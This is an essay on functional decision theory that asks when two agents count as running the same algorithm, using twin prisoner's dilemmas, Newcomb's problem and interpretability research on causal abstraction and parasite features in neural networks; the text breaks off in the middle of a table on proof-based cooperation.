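FDT's purpose could at least guide the choice. The agent wants to know what its partner will do, and the partner's speed and memory use usually don't matter for that. In *I Want to Review FDT; Are my Criticisms Legitimate?* (2017), DragonGod complains that FDT is really an "algorithmic decision theory". Quicksort and insertion sort use different steps but always produce the same sorted list, and DragonGod wants a decision theory to recognise when decision procedures agree in this way. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who replied to the post, agrees and thinks Soares would too. Yudkowsky and Soares's official definition mentions only functions, so it already seems to do what DragonGod asks.

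### When sameness depends on the choice

Comparing programs by the functions they compute avoids the problem with quicksort, because two programs either give the same output for every input or they don't. But the agent's choice in the current dilemma is one of those outputs, so whether a partner computes the same function may depend on the decision that FDT is supposed to guide.

The table shows what happens with the stranger who always cooperates and with another who always defects. As before, we consider only the function's output in this dilemma.

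| | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger always cooperates | same function, so FDT says to cooperate | different functions, so FDT says to defect |
| Stranger always defects | different functions, so FDT says to defect | same function, so FDT says to cooperate |

If the stranger always cooperates, making either choice makes that choice correct by FDT's standard, so the theory doesn't select one. If the stranger always defects, making either choice makes that choice incorrect. If the agent is deterministic, there may already be a fact about what it will choose, but this doesn't help, because FDT was meant to tell the agent what to choose.

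Bentham's Bulldog presents a version of the second case in which the partner is psychologically identical to the agent at all times before the dilemma and then defects. It seems the agent should defect too, but then both are running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. If the agent cooperates, they are running different algorithms, which is a reason to defect.

One might object that this situation is impossible, because an agent who bases its choice on its partner's can't be running the same algorithm as a partner who doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we should imagine an agent who doesn't base its choice on its partner's, and ask what it has most objective reason to do, meaning what would be best given all the facts, including those it doesn't know.

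The objection suggests that FDT should compare only processes that do not depend on each other's choices. This rule would handle an agent who has watched its partner defect, because the two would then have different inputs. But it would not remove the puzzle in the table, which does not require the agent to know what the stranger will do. The rule would also exclude Newcomb's predictor, which bases its prediction on information about the agent, and programs that base their choices on each other's source code. Supporters of FDT want to count at least some of these cases as dependence.

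A better reply is to define sameness by something that doesn't depend on the choice, such as the agent's code. If the agent and its partner run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they can't choose differently, so the situation that Bentham's Bulldog describes never arises. If a cosmic ray made the partner defect, we could treat this as a malfunction, as we would if one made a calculator show the wrong sum. FDT would still recommend cooperating, and there would be no paradox, even though the agent would get nothing on that occasion.

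This reply handles the identical twin, but it compares the processes behind the choice as well as the choice, so a defender of FDT again has to say how much of those processes must match.

### Ignoring whatever makes no difference

One proposal is to compare agents at the coarsest level of detail that preserves the behaviour relevant to the decision. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes roughly this approach. Its examples of matching pairs include a bubble sort and a quicksort, a compiled and an interpreted version of one program, and two chess engines that always pick the same move. When an agent faces its own copy, the two share every detail of their thinking, but the agent only needs to know that "we will both cooperate, or both defect".

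This gives the right result for the rewrite. To exclude the stranger who always cooperates, we have to look beyond the present dilemma, where the stranger matches the agent whenever the agent cooperates. If the partner's move came from a coin toss, an FDT agent would defect, but this stranger would still cooperate. The proposal does not specify which situations to include. If we include every possible situation, someone who reasons about this dilemma exactly as the agent does would fail to match if they would order a different lunch.

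The commenter who described the red and blue rooms suggests another test, which is whether knowing one process's output helps an agent work out the other's. If the agent already knows that the stranger always cooperates, the stranger fails this test, because supposing something about its own choice tells the agent nothing new about the stranger. The rewrite passes because the agent doesn't yet know what it or the rewrite will do. But the commenter admits that the test works only for programs that are hard enough to run that a shortcut would be noticeable. The test also makes dependence relative to what the agent already knows. If the agent had never heard of the stranger's habit, its own choice might be useful evidence about the stranger through an ordinary correlation, which FDT is supposed to ignore. The commenter avoids this by relying on proof, but that limits the test to cases where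 a proof is available.

### Similarity by degrees

Another proposal is to let similarity come in degrees, so that no single level of detail has to separate twins from strangers. This would suit the twin dilemma well, because with the original payoffs even a weak dependence makes cooperating worthwhile. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the partner's choice would change with the agent's, and that otherwise it is fixed. If the partner's cooperation is worth *B* to the agent, and the agent gains *g* by defecting, then cooperating is better when *q* × *B* is greater than *g*. In the original dilemma, *B* is $1,000,000 and *g* is $1,000, so *q* only has to exceed 1 in 1,000. If *B* were $2,000, *q* would have to exceed one half, and the agent would need a much better estimate of it.

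Demski suggests how such a number might arise, in a comment under MacAskill's post about the predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box. Demski imagines a Scottish agent who takes two boxes for a reason connected with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent imagines taking one box, it might also imagine those 10% doing so. That would change Scots' overall behaviour slightly, perhaps too little to affect the prediction. This is a sensible way to get a weak dependence, but the 10% is the share of Scots who have the relevant part of the agent's reasoning, so we still need a yes-or-no answer about whether each Scot has it.

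DragonGod proposes measuring similarity by the probability that two procedures agree on the problem at hand, instead of the probability that they are the same function. Suppose the agent's procedure always finds the correct answer, and its partner uses a shortcut that finds it 95% of the time. The two functions are different, so on DragonGod's reading FDT gives the connection between them no weight. But if there were a 95% chance that they would agree in the twin dilemma whatever the agent chose, cooperating would be worth $950,000 and defecting $51,000.

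But two agents can agree often without being connected in that way. An agent who cooperates in 95% of its dilemmas agrees 95% of the time with a stranger who always cooperates, but the stranger would still cooperate if the agent defected. Another commenter, Manfred, makes a related point in reply to Armstrong, who had asked whether the agent could just be uncertain about whether the functions are equivalent. Manfred grants that correlation might be all that matters with a predictor whose workings we can't see. But he thinks we need to consider what computations two agents perform, and not only their inputs and outputs, to learn how strong the correlation is or how far they depend on each other.

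Being uncertain whether two algorithms are the same is also different from thinking that they are partly the same. Assigning an 80% probability to their being the same assumes there is a fact of the matter, which critics deny. Describing them as 80% similar avoids that assumption but requires a measure of distance between algorithms, and Blass and colleagues say there is no natural one for programs. They compare the problem to clustering, the task of sorting data into natural groups, where researchers have many standards for a good grouping and little guidance on which to use. Even with a measure, FDT would need a rule for turning a similarity of 80% into a value for *q*.

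### One decision at a time

A third proposal is to ask only whether two agents are similar with respect to a particular decision. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of two negotiators from the same culture who respond in the same way to a very low offer but have little else in common. This is more realistic than requiring them to share a whole decision function, and a difference in what they eat for lunch no longer matters. An agent can also have different twins for different decisions.

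A single decision between two acts gives us very little to compare. Suppose two negotiators both refuse low offers, one to attract better offers and the other out of pride. If the first considers accepting, should they imagine the proud one accepting too? We can't answer this just from the fact that both refuse. We would have to compare their reasons and decide how closely those reasons must match.

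## Does a neural network run one particular algorithm?

Nobody can look inside two negotiators' heads in enough detail to compare the reasons behind their choices, but researchers have complete access to artificial neural networks. A network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons, and researchers can record every neuron's activity, change it and run the network again. Networks are therefore the clearest test of whether complete access to a system settles which algorithm it runs. Recent research on them does not discuss FDT, but it suggests that even with this access, which algorithm a network runs depends on how freely we may redescribe its neurons' activity.

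### Adding three numbers

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether an algorithm describes a network. It checks whether changes made inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b*, and then adds *c* to the result. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6, and on the hypothesis the intermediate sum is 3.
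2. Run it on 10, 20 and 40. It outputs 70, and the intermediate sum should be 30.
3. Pick the neurons that supposedly hold the intermediate sum. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace those neurons' activity with their activity from the second run.
4. Look at the output. The algorithm predicts 30 + 3 = 33.

The algorithm passes if the output matches its prediction for every pair of inputs. Algorithms that start with *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* compute the same function, but the first predicts 1 + 60 = 61 and the second predicts 2 + 50 = 52. So the test can distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every ordinary input.

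Whether a neural network runs one particular algorithm depends on the network. Suppose two networks both compute *a* + *b* + *c*. Each has one hidden layer, a layer between input and output, and adds up the values of the neurons in that layer to get the answer. The summing network has two hidden neurons, one holding *a* + *b* and the other holding *c*. The copying network has three, which hold *a*, *b* and *c*.

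| Algorithm | Prediction after the swap | Summing network | Copying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* first | 33 | passes | passes |
| *b* + *c* first | 61 | fails | passes |
| *a* + *c* first | 52 | fails | passes |

In the copying network, swapping in new values for the first two neurons gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33, and doing the same for the last two gives 1 + 20 + 40 = 61. The network passes the test for all three algorithms because the test lets a group of neurons represent a sum, even though no single neuron holds one. So the question of which two numbers the network adds first has no answer.

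We can rule out the algorithm that starts with *b* + *c* for the summing network. The network's hidden neurons are in the same state for 1, 2, 3 as for 2, 1, 3, but that algorithm predicts 61 after the swap in the first case and 62 in the second. No swap can produce both results from the same state, however we describe the neurons. When a network discards information, we can therefore rule out some algorithms under any description of its neurons.

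### Redescribing the activity

Trained networks seldom give each variable its own neurons. Researchers therefore describe a layer's state in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and translate the result back into neural activity. The translation rule, called an alignment map, must be reversible. A rotation is a simple example, since it only turns the axes along which we measure the activity.

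*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the need for such maps with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Atticus Geiger and other researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task, but they could match it to the network after rotating a layer's state. Chalmers's proposal that each component of a computation should occupy its own region of space seems too strict, because it would rule out this match.

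The paper therefore defines implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. A network might implement an algorithm if all reversible maps are allowed, but not if only rotations are allowed. Whether a suitable map exists is an objective matter once the class is fixed.

### Any algorithm for the same task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, causal abstraction matches any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

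- We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with all finite strings of text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers for the task that the algorithm solves.

The summing network breaks the second assumption, because it cannot tell 1, 2, 3 from 2, 1, 3. Language models mostly use a type of network called a transformer, and Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1. (The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how neurons affect one another.)

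The proof builds a map one layer at a time:

1. If we can list the inputs, we can list the states that a layer ever reaches. But a layer whose neurons can take any real number as a value has far more possible states than any list could hold, so almost all of its states go unused.
2. Choose new coordinates so that each coordinate, taken alone, identifies the entire input. There is room for this because we can give every item on a list its own real number.
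3. Let one coordinate stand for the algorithm's intermediate value. Since it identifies the input, it also fixes *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* or anything else that the algorithm might calculate from the input.
4. Swap that coordinate. One coordinate now points to the second input while the others point to the first. This never happens when the network runs normally, so we are still free to decide which state the combination stands for.
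5. Assign it an unused state that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts. There is always one available, because a whole region of states leads to each output.

The map in effect lists the algorithm's prediction for every swap. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, or fitting particular examples without capturing a general pattern. The proof also assumes neurons with unlimited precision, which no computer has.

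The map resembles Putnam's grouping of a rock's states, but Putnam's grouping fitted only a single run. This map gives the right result for every input and for every swap that uses activity the network can itself produce, so Chalmers's requirement about cases that don't actually occur is a much weaker reason to exclude it.

Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem covers only algorithms for the function that the network already computes. Sutter and colleagues also fix in advance how to read the network's inputs and outputs, which sets aside the problem of MacAskill's calculators. The theorem therefore removes the difference between sharing a function and sharing an algorithm, as Chalmers's device with a dial and a list of its inputs did for simpler machines, but it does not show that a network computes many functions at once. Losing that difference matters only if FDT has to compare algorithms,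 for example to exclude the stranger who cooperates out of habit.

### Networks that pass without learning anything

A map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also looked for maps in practice. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a map step by step to make swaps have the effects that an algorithm implies. They then scored each map by how often swaps had those effects on new examples. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons unchanged, one that rotates or reflects a layer's state, and a non-linear one that can also bend and fold the state. The non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks.

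In one experiment, a network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the task with two pairs and got more than 99% of answers right. With rotations, the score for the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network handles the comparison of pairs earlier. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

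For one algorithm, however, the score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object into an intermediate variable and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their maps were too small to encode so much detail. A map fitted to only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples the score never exceeded 55%. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it may have to be enormous.

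The next experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct continuation is "Juana". In the hypothesised algorithm, the intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match scored 100% for models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. The results mostly held when Sutter and colleagues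 repeated the comparison on five training runs of the largest model, although one run never learned the task and they found no good map for another.

A network can fail a task and still pass a test for an algorithm that solves it, because the score counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map and its reverse cancel out, so the network gives its usual wrong answer. With a swap, the map can push the network into a state that happens to produce the right answer. The network contributes a record of the sentence and a way of producing each name, and the map supplies the connection between them. Davidmanheim makes the same complaint about Putnam's rock.

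Comparing the network's ordinary answers with the algorithm's would immediately reveal these cases. An FDT agent that relied only on swaps might mistake a partner with random weights for its twin, but it could avoid this by also checking what the partner does.

### Two algorithms for one function

The experiment most relevant to FDT is in an appendix. Let *p*, *q* and *r* each be true or false. The formula "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" always has the same value as "*q* and (*p* or *r*)". The formulas describe two algorithms for the same function. The first works out "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *r*", then combines the results, while the second works out "*p* or *r*" and combines the result with *q*.

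Sutter and colleagues trained one network specifically to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. Both got more than 99.9% of answers right. The approximate scores in the second layer and beyond were:

| Network trained to use | Maps allowed | "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" | "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" | rotations | 100% | 75% |
| "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" | non-linear | near 100% | near 100% |
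| "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" | rotations | 65% | 100% |
| "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" | non-linear | 100% | 100% |

The test recovers the algorithm that each network was trained to use when the maps are rotations, but it can't distinguish the networks when the maps are non-linear.

Suppose that two agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma have decision procedures that differ in this way, and that under FDT they cooperate only if they run the same algorithm. If they allow only rotations, each defects because it concludes that the other runs a different algorithm. If they allow non-linear maps, they count as running the same algorithm and cooperate, even though neither decision procedure has changed.

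The trained networks also show why it would be premature to conclude that there is never a fact about which algorithm a network runs. The researchers built a particular algorithm into each network, and the simpler maps found it. A defender of FDT could reasonably take this as evidence that rotations track something real, but would still have to justify preferring them when nobody knows the answer in advance. In the Pythia experiment, the score with rotations rose along with the model's own performance, which inclined Sutter and colleagues to think that the model encodes the information linearly. They admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

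Several algorithms can also fit one network without exotic maps, as the copying network illustrates. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that more than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. One algorithm can also match different parts of a network.

### What a good map should predict

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the theorem to Putnam and Searle, whom Sutter and colleagues do not discuss, and treats it as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. It accepts, without proposing a stricter definition of implementation, that the network does implement all these algorithms under unrestricted maps, because each map provides a complete recipe for controlling the network. Anyone can use the map to find out what would happen if the intermediate value were different.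 But the paper denies that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour.

The paper gives the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part checks whether the first pair matches. Another part computes the circuit's final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but we can recover the result of that check by comparing the two parts' outputs. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the natural algorithm, which checks both pairs. Many people would say that it doesn't *really* run that algorithm. The paper traces this reaction to what we want from explanations.

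We usually want to predict what a system will do with new examples, or after further training, as well as describe what it did on the examples we have seen. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If they fail, we should withdraw the claim about the algorithm. On this view, a map is justified if it helps to predict such cases. The paper cites work in which linear maps helped to predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to another currency.

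The Pythia results provide some support. In a further test, Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the map and a different set to score it. For the model with random weights, even the non-linear map failed. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did fairly well. Testing a map on new names therefore separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not, without a rule against non-linear maps.

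This requirement sometimes leaves more than one algorithm. In the experiment with *p*, *q* and *r*, both algorithms still passed when the researchers scored the maps on fresh inputs. Those inputs were of the same kind as before, so a harder test might have separated the two. But if two algorithms agree on every possible input, predictions about ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them. Only predictions about what happens after damage, swaps or further training could.

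The paper also says that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the maps their theorem guarantees. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned near-perfect maps for several others, so a defender of FDT cannot count on the unwanted maps being too hard to find.

Prediction is a better criterion for FDT than evolutionary function or designers' intentions, but it is not enough. The stranger who always cooperates is perfectly predictable, yet his action doesn't depend on the agent's choice. According to the paper, the right restrictions will also probably differ between biological and artificial systems, and between tasks, but the person facing Newcomb's predictor needs a single standard that applies to both a brain and a computer.

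### Features the network does not use

Many researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch or skew a layer's state but cannot bend it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restriction is not enough. The paper, which shares several researchers with the earlier one, starts with a thought experiment.

Suppose a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Adding a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female, but has no outgoing connections, wouldn't change the model's behavior. But because of the extra neuron, a swap could then suggest that the model runs an absurd algorithm that writes "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

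Let *g* be the extra neuron's activity, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let *n* be activity that pushes the verb towards the plural, and suppose it is 0 for both sentences. The new coordinates *s* = *g* + *n* and *d* = *g* − *n* amount to a rotation by 45 degrees with some stretching. Both are −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". If we run the sentence about the man but take *s* from the sentence about the woman, then *s* = 1 and *d* = −1, so *n* = (*s* − *d*)/2 = 1. The swap has pushed the verb towards the plural, although gender never influences the verb when the model runs normally.

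*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as one that a map creates by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. The paper proves that a linear map can do this whenever a network has both directions and the inputs are separated clearly enough. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers then found such features in real models. They applied a rotation, followed by a linear map that affected only two coordinates, and swapped one of those coordinates. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Nobody would say the model runs that algorithm, which its ordinary behaviour contradicts.

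The second case is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a reasonable hypothesis about a model that does the task well. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. The hypothesis, taken from an established benchmark for this kind of research, is that a model adds the units, adds the tens, and uses an intermediate variable to record whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91 the variable is "yes", and for 18 + 11 = 29 it is "no". If we swap "no" into the first sum, the answer should change to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

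The researchers argue that the success is spurious. When they plotted the two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and moving along the perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. In a genuine case, where whether the subject is singular or plural determines the verb's form, the two directions were not perpendicular. The researchers could also use the direction that detects carrying to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying a one.

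They also removed the two coordinates and let the model continue. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these coordinates to add. It isn't proof, because the drop is slightly larger than with random coordinates and, as the researchers note, language models can compensate for missing parts.

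This work suggests a way to answer the critics, because its experiments separate what a network uses from what a map makes it appear to use. But the separation depends on a notion of causal independence between directions, which the paper defines only informally. It gives two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated subjects, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one does not affect the other's influence. A critic can reply that calling a feature spurious already requires some idea of how the network really works.

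A parasite feature could lead an FDT agent to mistake a defector for its twin. Suppose a partner's network detects whether it is playing against a copy of itself but ignores this signal and always defects. If another direction in the network's activity can steer it towards cooperating, a linear map could combine that direction with the unused signal, and swaps would then suggest that the network runs the algorithm "cooperate with copies". An agent that trusted this result would cooperate and get nothing. Watching the partner play against a copy would reveal the error, but a similar check wouldn't help in the addition case, because the model's ordinary answers are right.

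### Copies, versions and strangers

None of this matters for two exact copies of a network, for the same reason it doesn't matter for atom-for-atom duplicates of a brain. Whichever class of maps we allow, any map that matches one copy to an algorithm also matches the other to the same algorithm. An FDT agent that knows its partner is an exact copy and has received the same input doesn't need to know which of those algorithms is the real one.

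Two successive versions of a model, like the versions of Claude that Bentham's Bulldog asks about, are a harder case. Someone could find a map for the earlier version and check whether it works on the later one unchanged. If it did, that would be good evidence that both versions share whatever the map picked out. If it failed, the later version might run a different algorithm, or the same one in different coordinates, and we would have to decide how far to let the map change.

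For networks with separate origins, the class of maps can decide the result:

| Maps allowed | What this means for comparing two decision-makers |
|---|---|
| None, only neurons as they stand | Networks can fail to match although a rotation would reveal the same algorithm in both |
| Rotations | Can separate two algorithms for one function, but may miss an algorithm that a network encodes non-linearly |
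| All linear maps | Finds more shared algorithms, but also more parasite features |
| All reversible maps | Under the theorem's assumptions, networks that compute the same function share every algorithm for it |

Allowing all reversible maps would be harmless if we could check every input, but a network that reads text has infinitely many possible inputs, and the dilemma in question may be new to both networks. Knowing that both run the same algorithm would be a reason to expect them to agree on the new dilemma too. A match provides that reason only if the map also works for inputs other than those used to find it.

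## Can the theory manage without a fact about which algorithm is running?

A match between two networks is useful to an FDT agent only because it gives the agent reason to expect certain behaviour from the other network. Some supporters of FDT think the agent can look for such reasons directly, without settling which algorithm anything runs. It might find a relabelling that links the two processes, deduce the other's behaviour from its own, or assign a probability to the dependence between them.

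### Relabelling

A commenter under MacAskill's post gave a short version of the relabelling reply in 2019. The commenter says the two calculators are isomorphic, much as they would be if they used different number systems, so we don't have to decide whether they run the same algorithm. Suppose the predictor's simulation gives its answers in French. If the agent says "one box", the simulation outputs "une boîte", and if the agent says "two boxes", it outputs "deux boîtes". The agent picks the better of these two pairs of answers. The simulation differs from the agent in weight, speed and power use, but the money in the box doesn't depend on any of those.

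Pragmatic FDT, the variant whose author counts MacAskill's calculators as a match, turns this reply into a procedure. Let *f* be the rule that links the agent's inputs to its outputs, and let *g* be the corresponding rule for some other process. Let φ be a reversible translation from the agent's inputs and outputs to the other process's. The two are isomorphic if

*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ<sup>−1</sup>

In words, we take an input to the other process, translate it into the agent's terms, apply *f*, and translate the answer back. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds a minus sign to the outputs or removes one. The translation doesn't have to cover everything. For example, it can leave out a key that only one calculator has, or what happens when someone jumps on one of them.

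A pragmatic FDT agent then decides in four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth. This is the default.
2. Search for isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world that are likely to be real.
3. For each one, find the way of choosing that has the highest expected value. If the isomorphism is real, the other process changes along with the agent's choice. If it isn't, the agent has played into a world that ignores it, and CDT's calculation applies. The agent weights the two cases by their probabilities.
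4. Adopt the isomorphism that offers the highest expected value, provided that it beats the default. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

The agent must be able to check the isomorphism by ordinary means, such as comparing code or trying many inputs to find one on which the two processes disagree. The isomorphism must also be exploitable, meaning that the agent can gain by acting on it. These conditions are meant to answer MacAskill's worry about the US economy. Nobody has proposed a plausible isomorphism between a person's brain and the economy that the person could exploit, or given a reason to think one exists.

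This answer is reasonable if FDT is about what an agent should do given its evidence, because an agent has no reason to act on a match it hasn't noticed. The answer also makes the theory's advice depend on the agent's skill at finding matches. The author accepts this and says that agents with different abilities will legitimately decide differently.

Pragmatic FDT also deals well with the predictor who calls the red lamp "one box" but fills the opaque box on green. The agent can ignore the predictor's labels, and it pairs "one box" with green because that is when the predictor puts the money in the box.

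### Matches that come too easily

Relabelling alone is a very weak test, because in a single choice between two acts we can match the agent to a coin someone has just tossed by pairing whatever the agent does with whichever way the coin landed.

Considering more situations helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent and another process each respond to ten situations with one of two outputs. The other process then has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns of response. If we know which of its situations corresponds to which of the agent's, only two of those patterns match: the agent's own pattern and the same pattern with the outputs swapped. But the definition also lets us relabel the inputs. If the agent takes one box in five of the ten situations, we can match it to any process that gives each output five times. There are 252 such patterns, so about a quarter of processes that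 responded at random would match the agent.

To learn which situations and outputs belong together, the agent therefore needs evidence about how the two processes vary together. Pragmatic FDT does not simply follow correlations, though. In one of its examples, a predictor checks only for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. The only candidate isomorphism pairs the agent's decision with its gene, and pragmatic FDT rules it out because nobody could confirm it without seeing the gene change depending on the decision. So the agent takes both boxes and hopes to have the right gene. The same agent takes one box when the predictor uses a simulation that is right only 99% of the time. It therefore acts on the weaker correlation and ignores the stronger one, whereas an EDT agent would take one box in both cases.

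But nobody sees the simulator's prediction change with the decision either, since the predictor has already left when the agent chooses. The author suggests using randomised trials to test whether a predictor tracks people's decision-making or only a superficial trait. For example, before the predictor examines a group of volunteers, a randomly chosen half could hear a persuasive argument for taking both boxes. If the predictor simulates brains, its predictions for that half will change along with their choices. If it reads a gene, its predictions will stay the same, because an argument can't change people's genes.

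This trial establishes that something in the volunteers' reasoning influences both what they choose and what the predictor expects. That is an ordinary causal fact, and establishing it doesn't require anyone to say which algorithm a brain runs. This is an advantage over the accounts of implementation offered by Chalmers, Shagrir and others, which have to begin with what the brain computes.

But suppose the volunteers hear the argument after the predictor has examined them. Their choices change and the predictions stay the same, even if the predictor simulates brains. An agent in front of the two boxes has also already been examined. A supporter of FDT will say that the earlier trial is the relevant one, because the predictor examined the reasoning that is now producing the choice. A supporter of CDT will say that the later trial is relevant, because the agent acts too late to change the prediction.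 They agree about the results of both trials, so no trial of this kind can settle which of them is right.

Repeated play gives a similar result. In a forum thread called *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a researcher on the theory of AI points out that almost any reasonable program that learns by trial and error will end up taking one box if it faces Newcomb's problem round after round. The box tends to be full when the program takes only that box, and the program treats this as an effect of its choice. The researcher's explanation is that a learner that infers causes from correlations will also count some logical connections as causal. With the gene, such a learner would presumably come to take both boxes, since its gene would stay the same from round to round whatever it did. So it could tell the two predictors apart without any theory of algorithms. But someone who faces the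 boxes only once has no such history to learn from.

### Causation under another name?

These tests all look for something that influences both the choice and the prediction, so pragmatic FDT may just be a causal theory with a better model of the problem. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who reads the original FDT in much this way. The correspondent thinks the fault lies in how people formalise problems that contain very good predictors, not in their decision theories. On this reading, FDT shows how to formalise such problems by treating the agent as choosing between possible outputs, and Pearl's standard methods then give the right answer.

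If FDT is read causally, arrows run from the agent's decision process to both its act and the prediction, and the agent intervenes on the process. This works for Newcomb's predictor, who has examined the process, and for twins with a shared upbringing, but not for the human and alien calculators. No experiment on a calculator here would change what an alien calculator displays on the far side of the universe, and the two have no common cause that anyone could alter. The same is true of the two species that independently arrive at the same theory of rational choice. Anyone who reads FDT causally has to deny that there is dependence in these cases, although Yudkowsky and Soares present them as clear examples of it.

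Pragmatic FDT can keep them, since it would treat two processes as isomorphic, at least provisionally, if an honest search found no input on which they differ. But even if two calculators agree on every sum anyone tries, it may not be true that one would have displayed something else if the other had. The third step of the procedure infers from the match between two processes that the other changes along with the agent's choice. That inference is mistaken for a stranger who cooperates out of habit. We wanted a theory of dependence to tell us whether it is correct for the alien calculator.

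Pragmatic FDT's author suggests, in a footnote labelled speculative, that there is no causation, only correlation. On this view, we say that flipping a switch causes a light to come on because we think the switch could have been in another position and the light would then have been off, while the light could have been off without the switch having moved. If that is right, FDT can't be criticized for relying on causation under another name, since causation is only a way of sorting correlations. But the sorting depends on what we say could have been different and what else would then have changed, and FDT and CDT disagree about this in Newcomb's problem.

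### Deducing what the twin will do

An agent that can prove how another process will behave doesn't need trials or records. The commenter who imagined twins written in C and case-swapped C counts even MacAskill's calculators as running the same algorithm, because knowing what one displays helps us work out what the other displays.

The proof about the twins, which exchanges "red" and "blue" in a record of the agent's steps, rests on the premises that the program treats the two colours alike and that translating it into the case-swapped language never changes its behaviour. The agent can't write out the full record, which would have to contain this reasoning and so be longer than itself, so it has to reason about the record in general terms. It can still check both premises by examining program text. Neither premise includes a claim about what a voltage stands for, or a claim that the two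 programs express the same algorithm. If the program contained a special instruction to defect in red rooms, the first premise would be false and the proof would rightly fail.

DiGiovanni asks in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* why so many online writers on decision theory think of agents as algorithms. One reply gives the general version of the commenter's method. If an AI knows its own source code S, we can define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from the statement "S outputs X".

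Researchers have built formal models that work this way. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate with an opponent if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, which a program that recognises only its own text can't do. Modal UDT, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, uses proofs to compare acts. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some act leads to each one, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the search goes as follows:

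| Claim it tries to prove | Against its twin | Against a stranger whose program always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Some act gets me $1,001,000 | no proof | proof for defecting, so it defects |
| Some act gets me $1,000,000 | proof for cooperating, so it cooperates | not reached |

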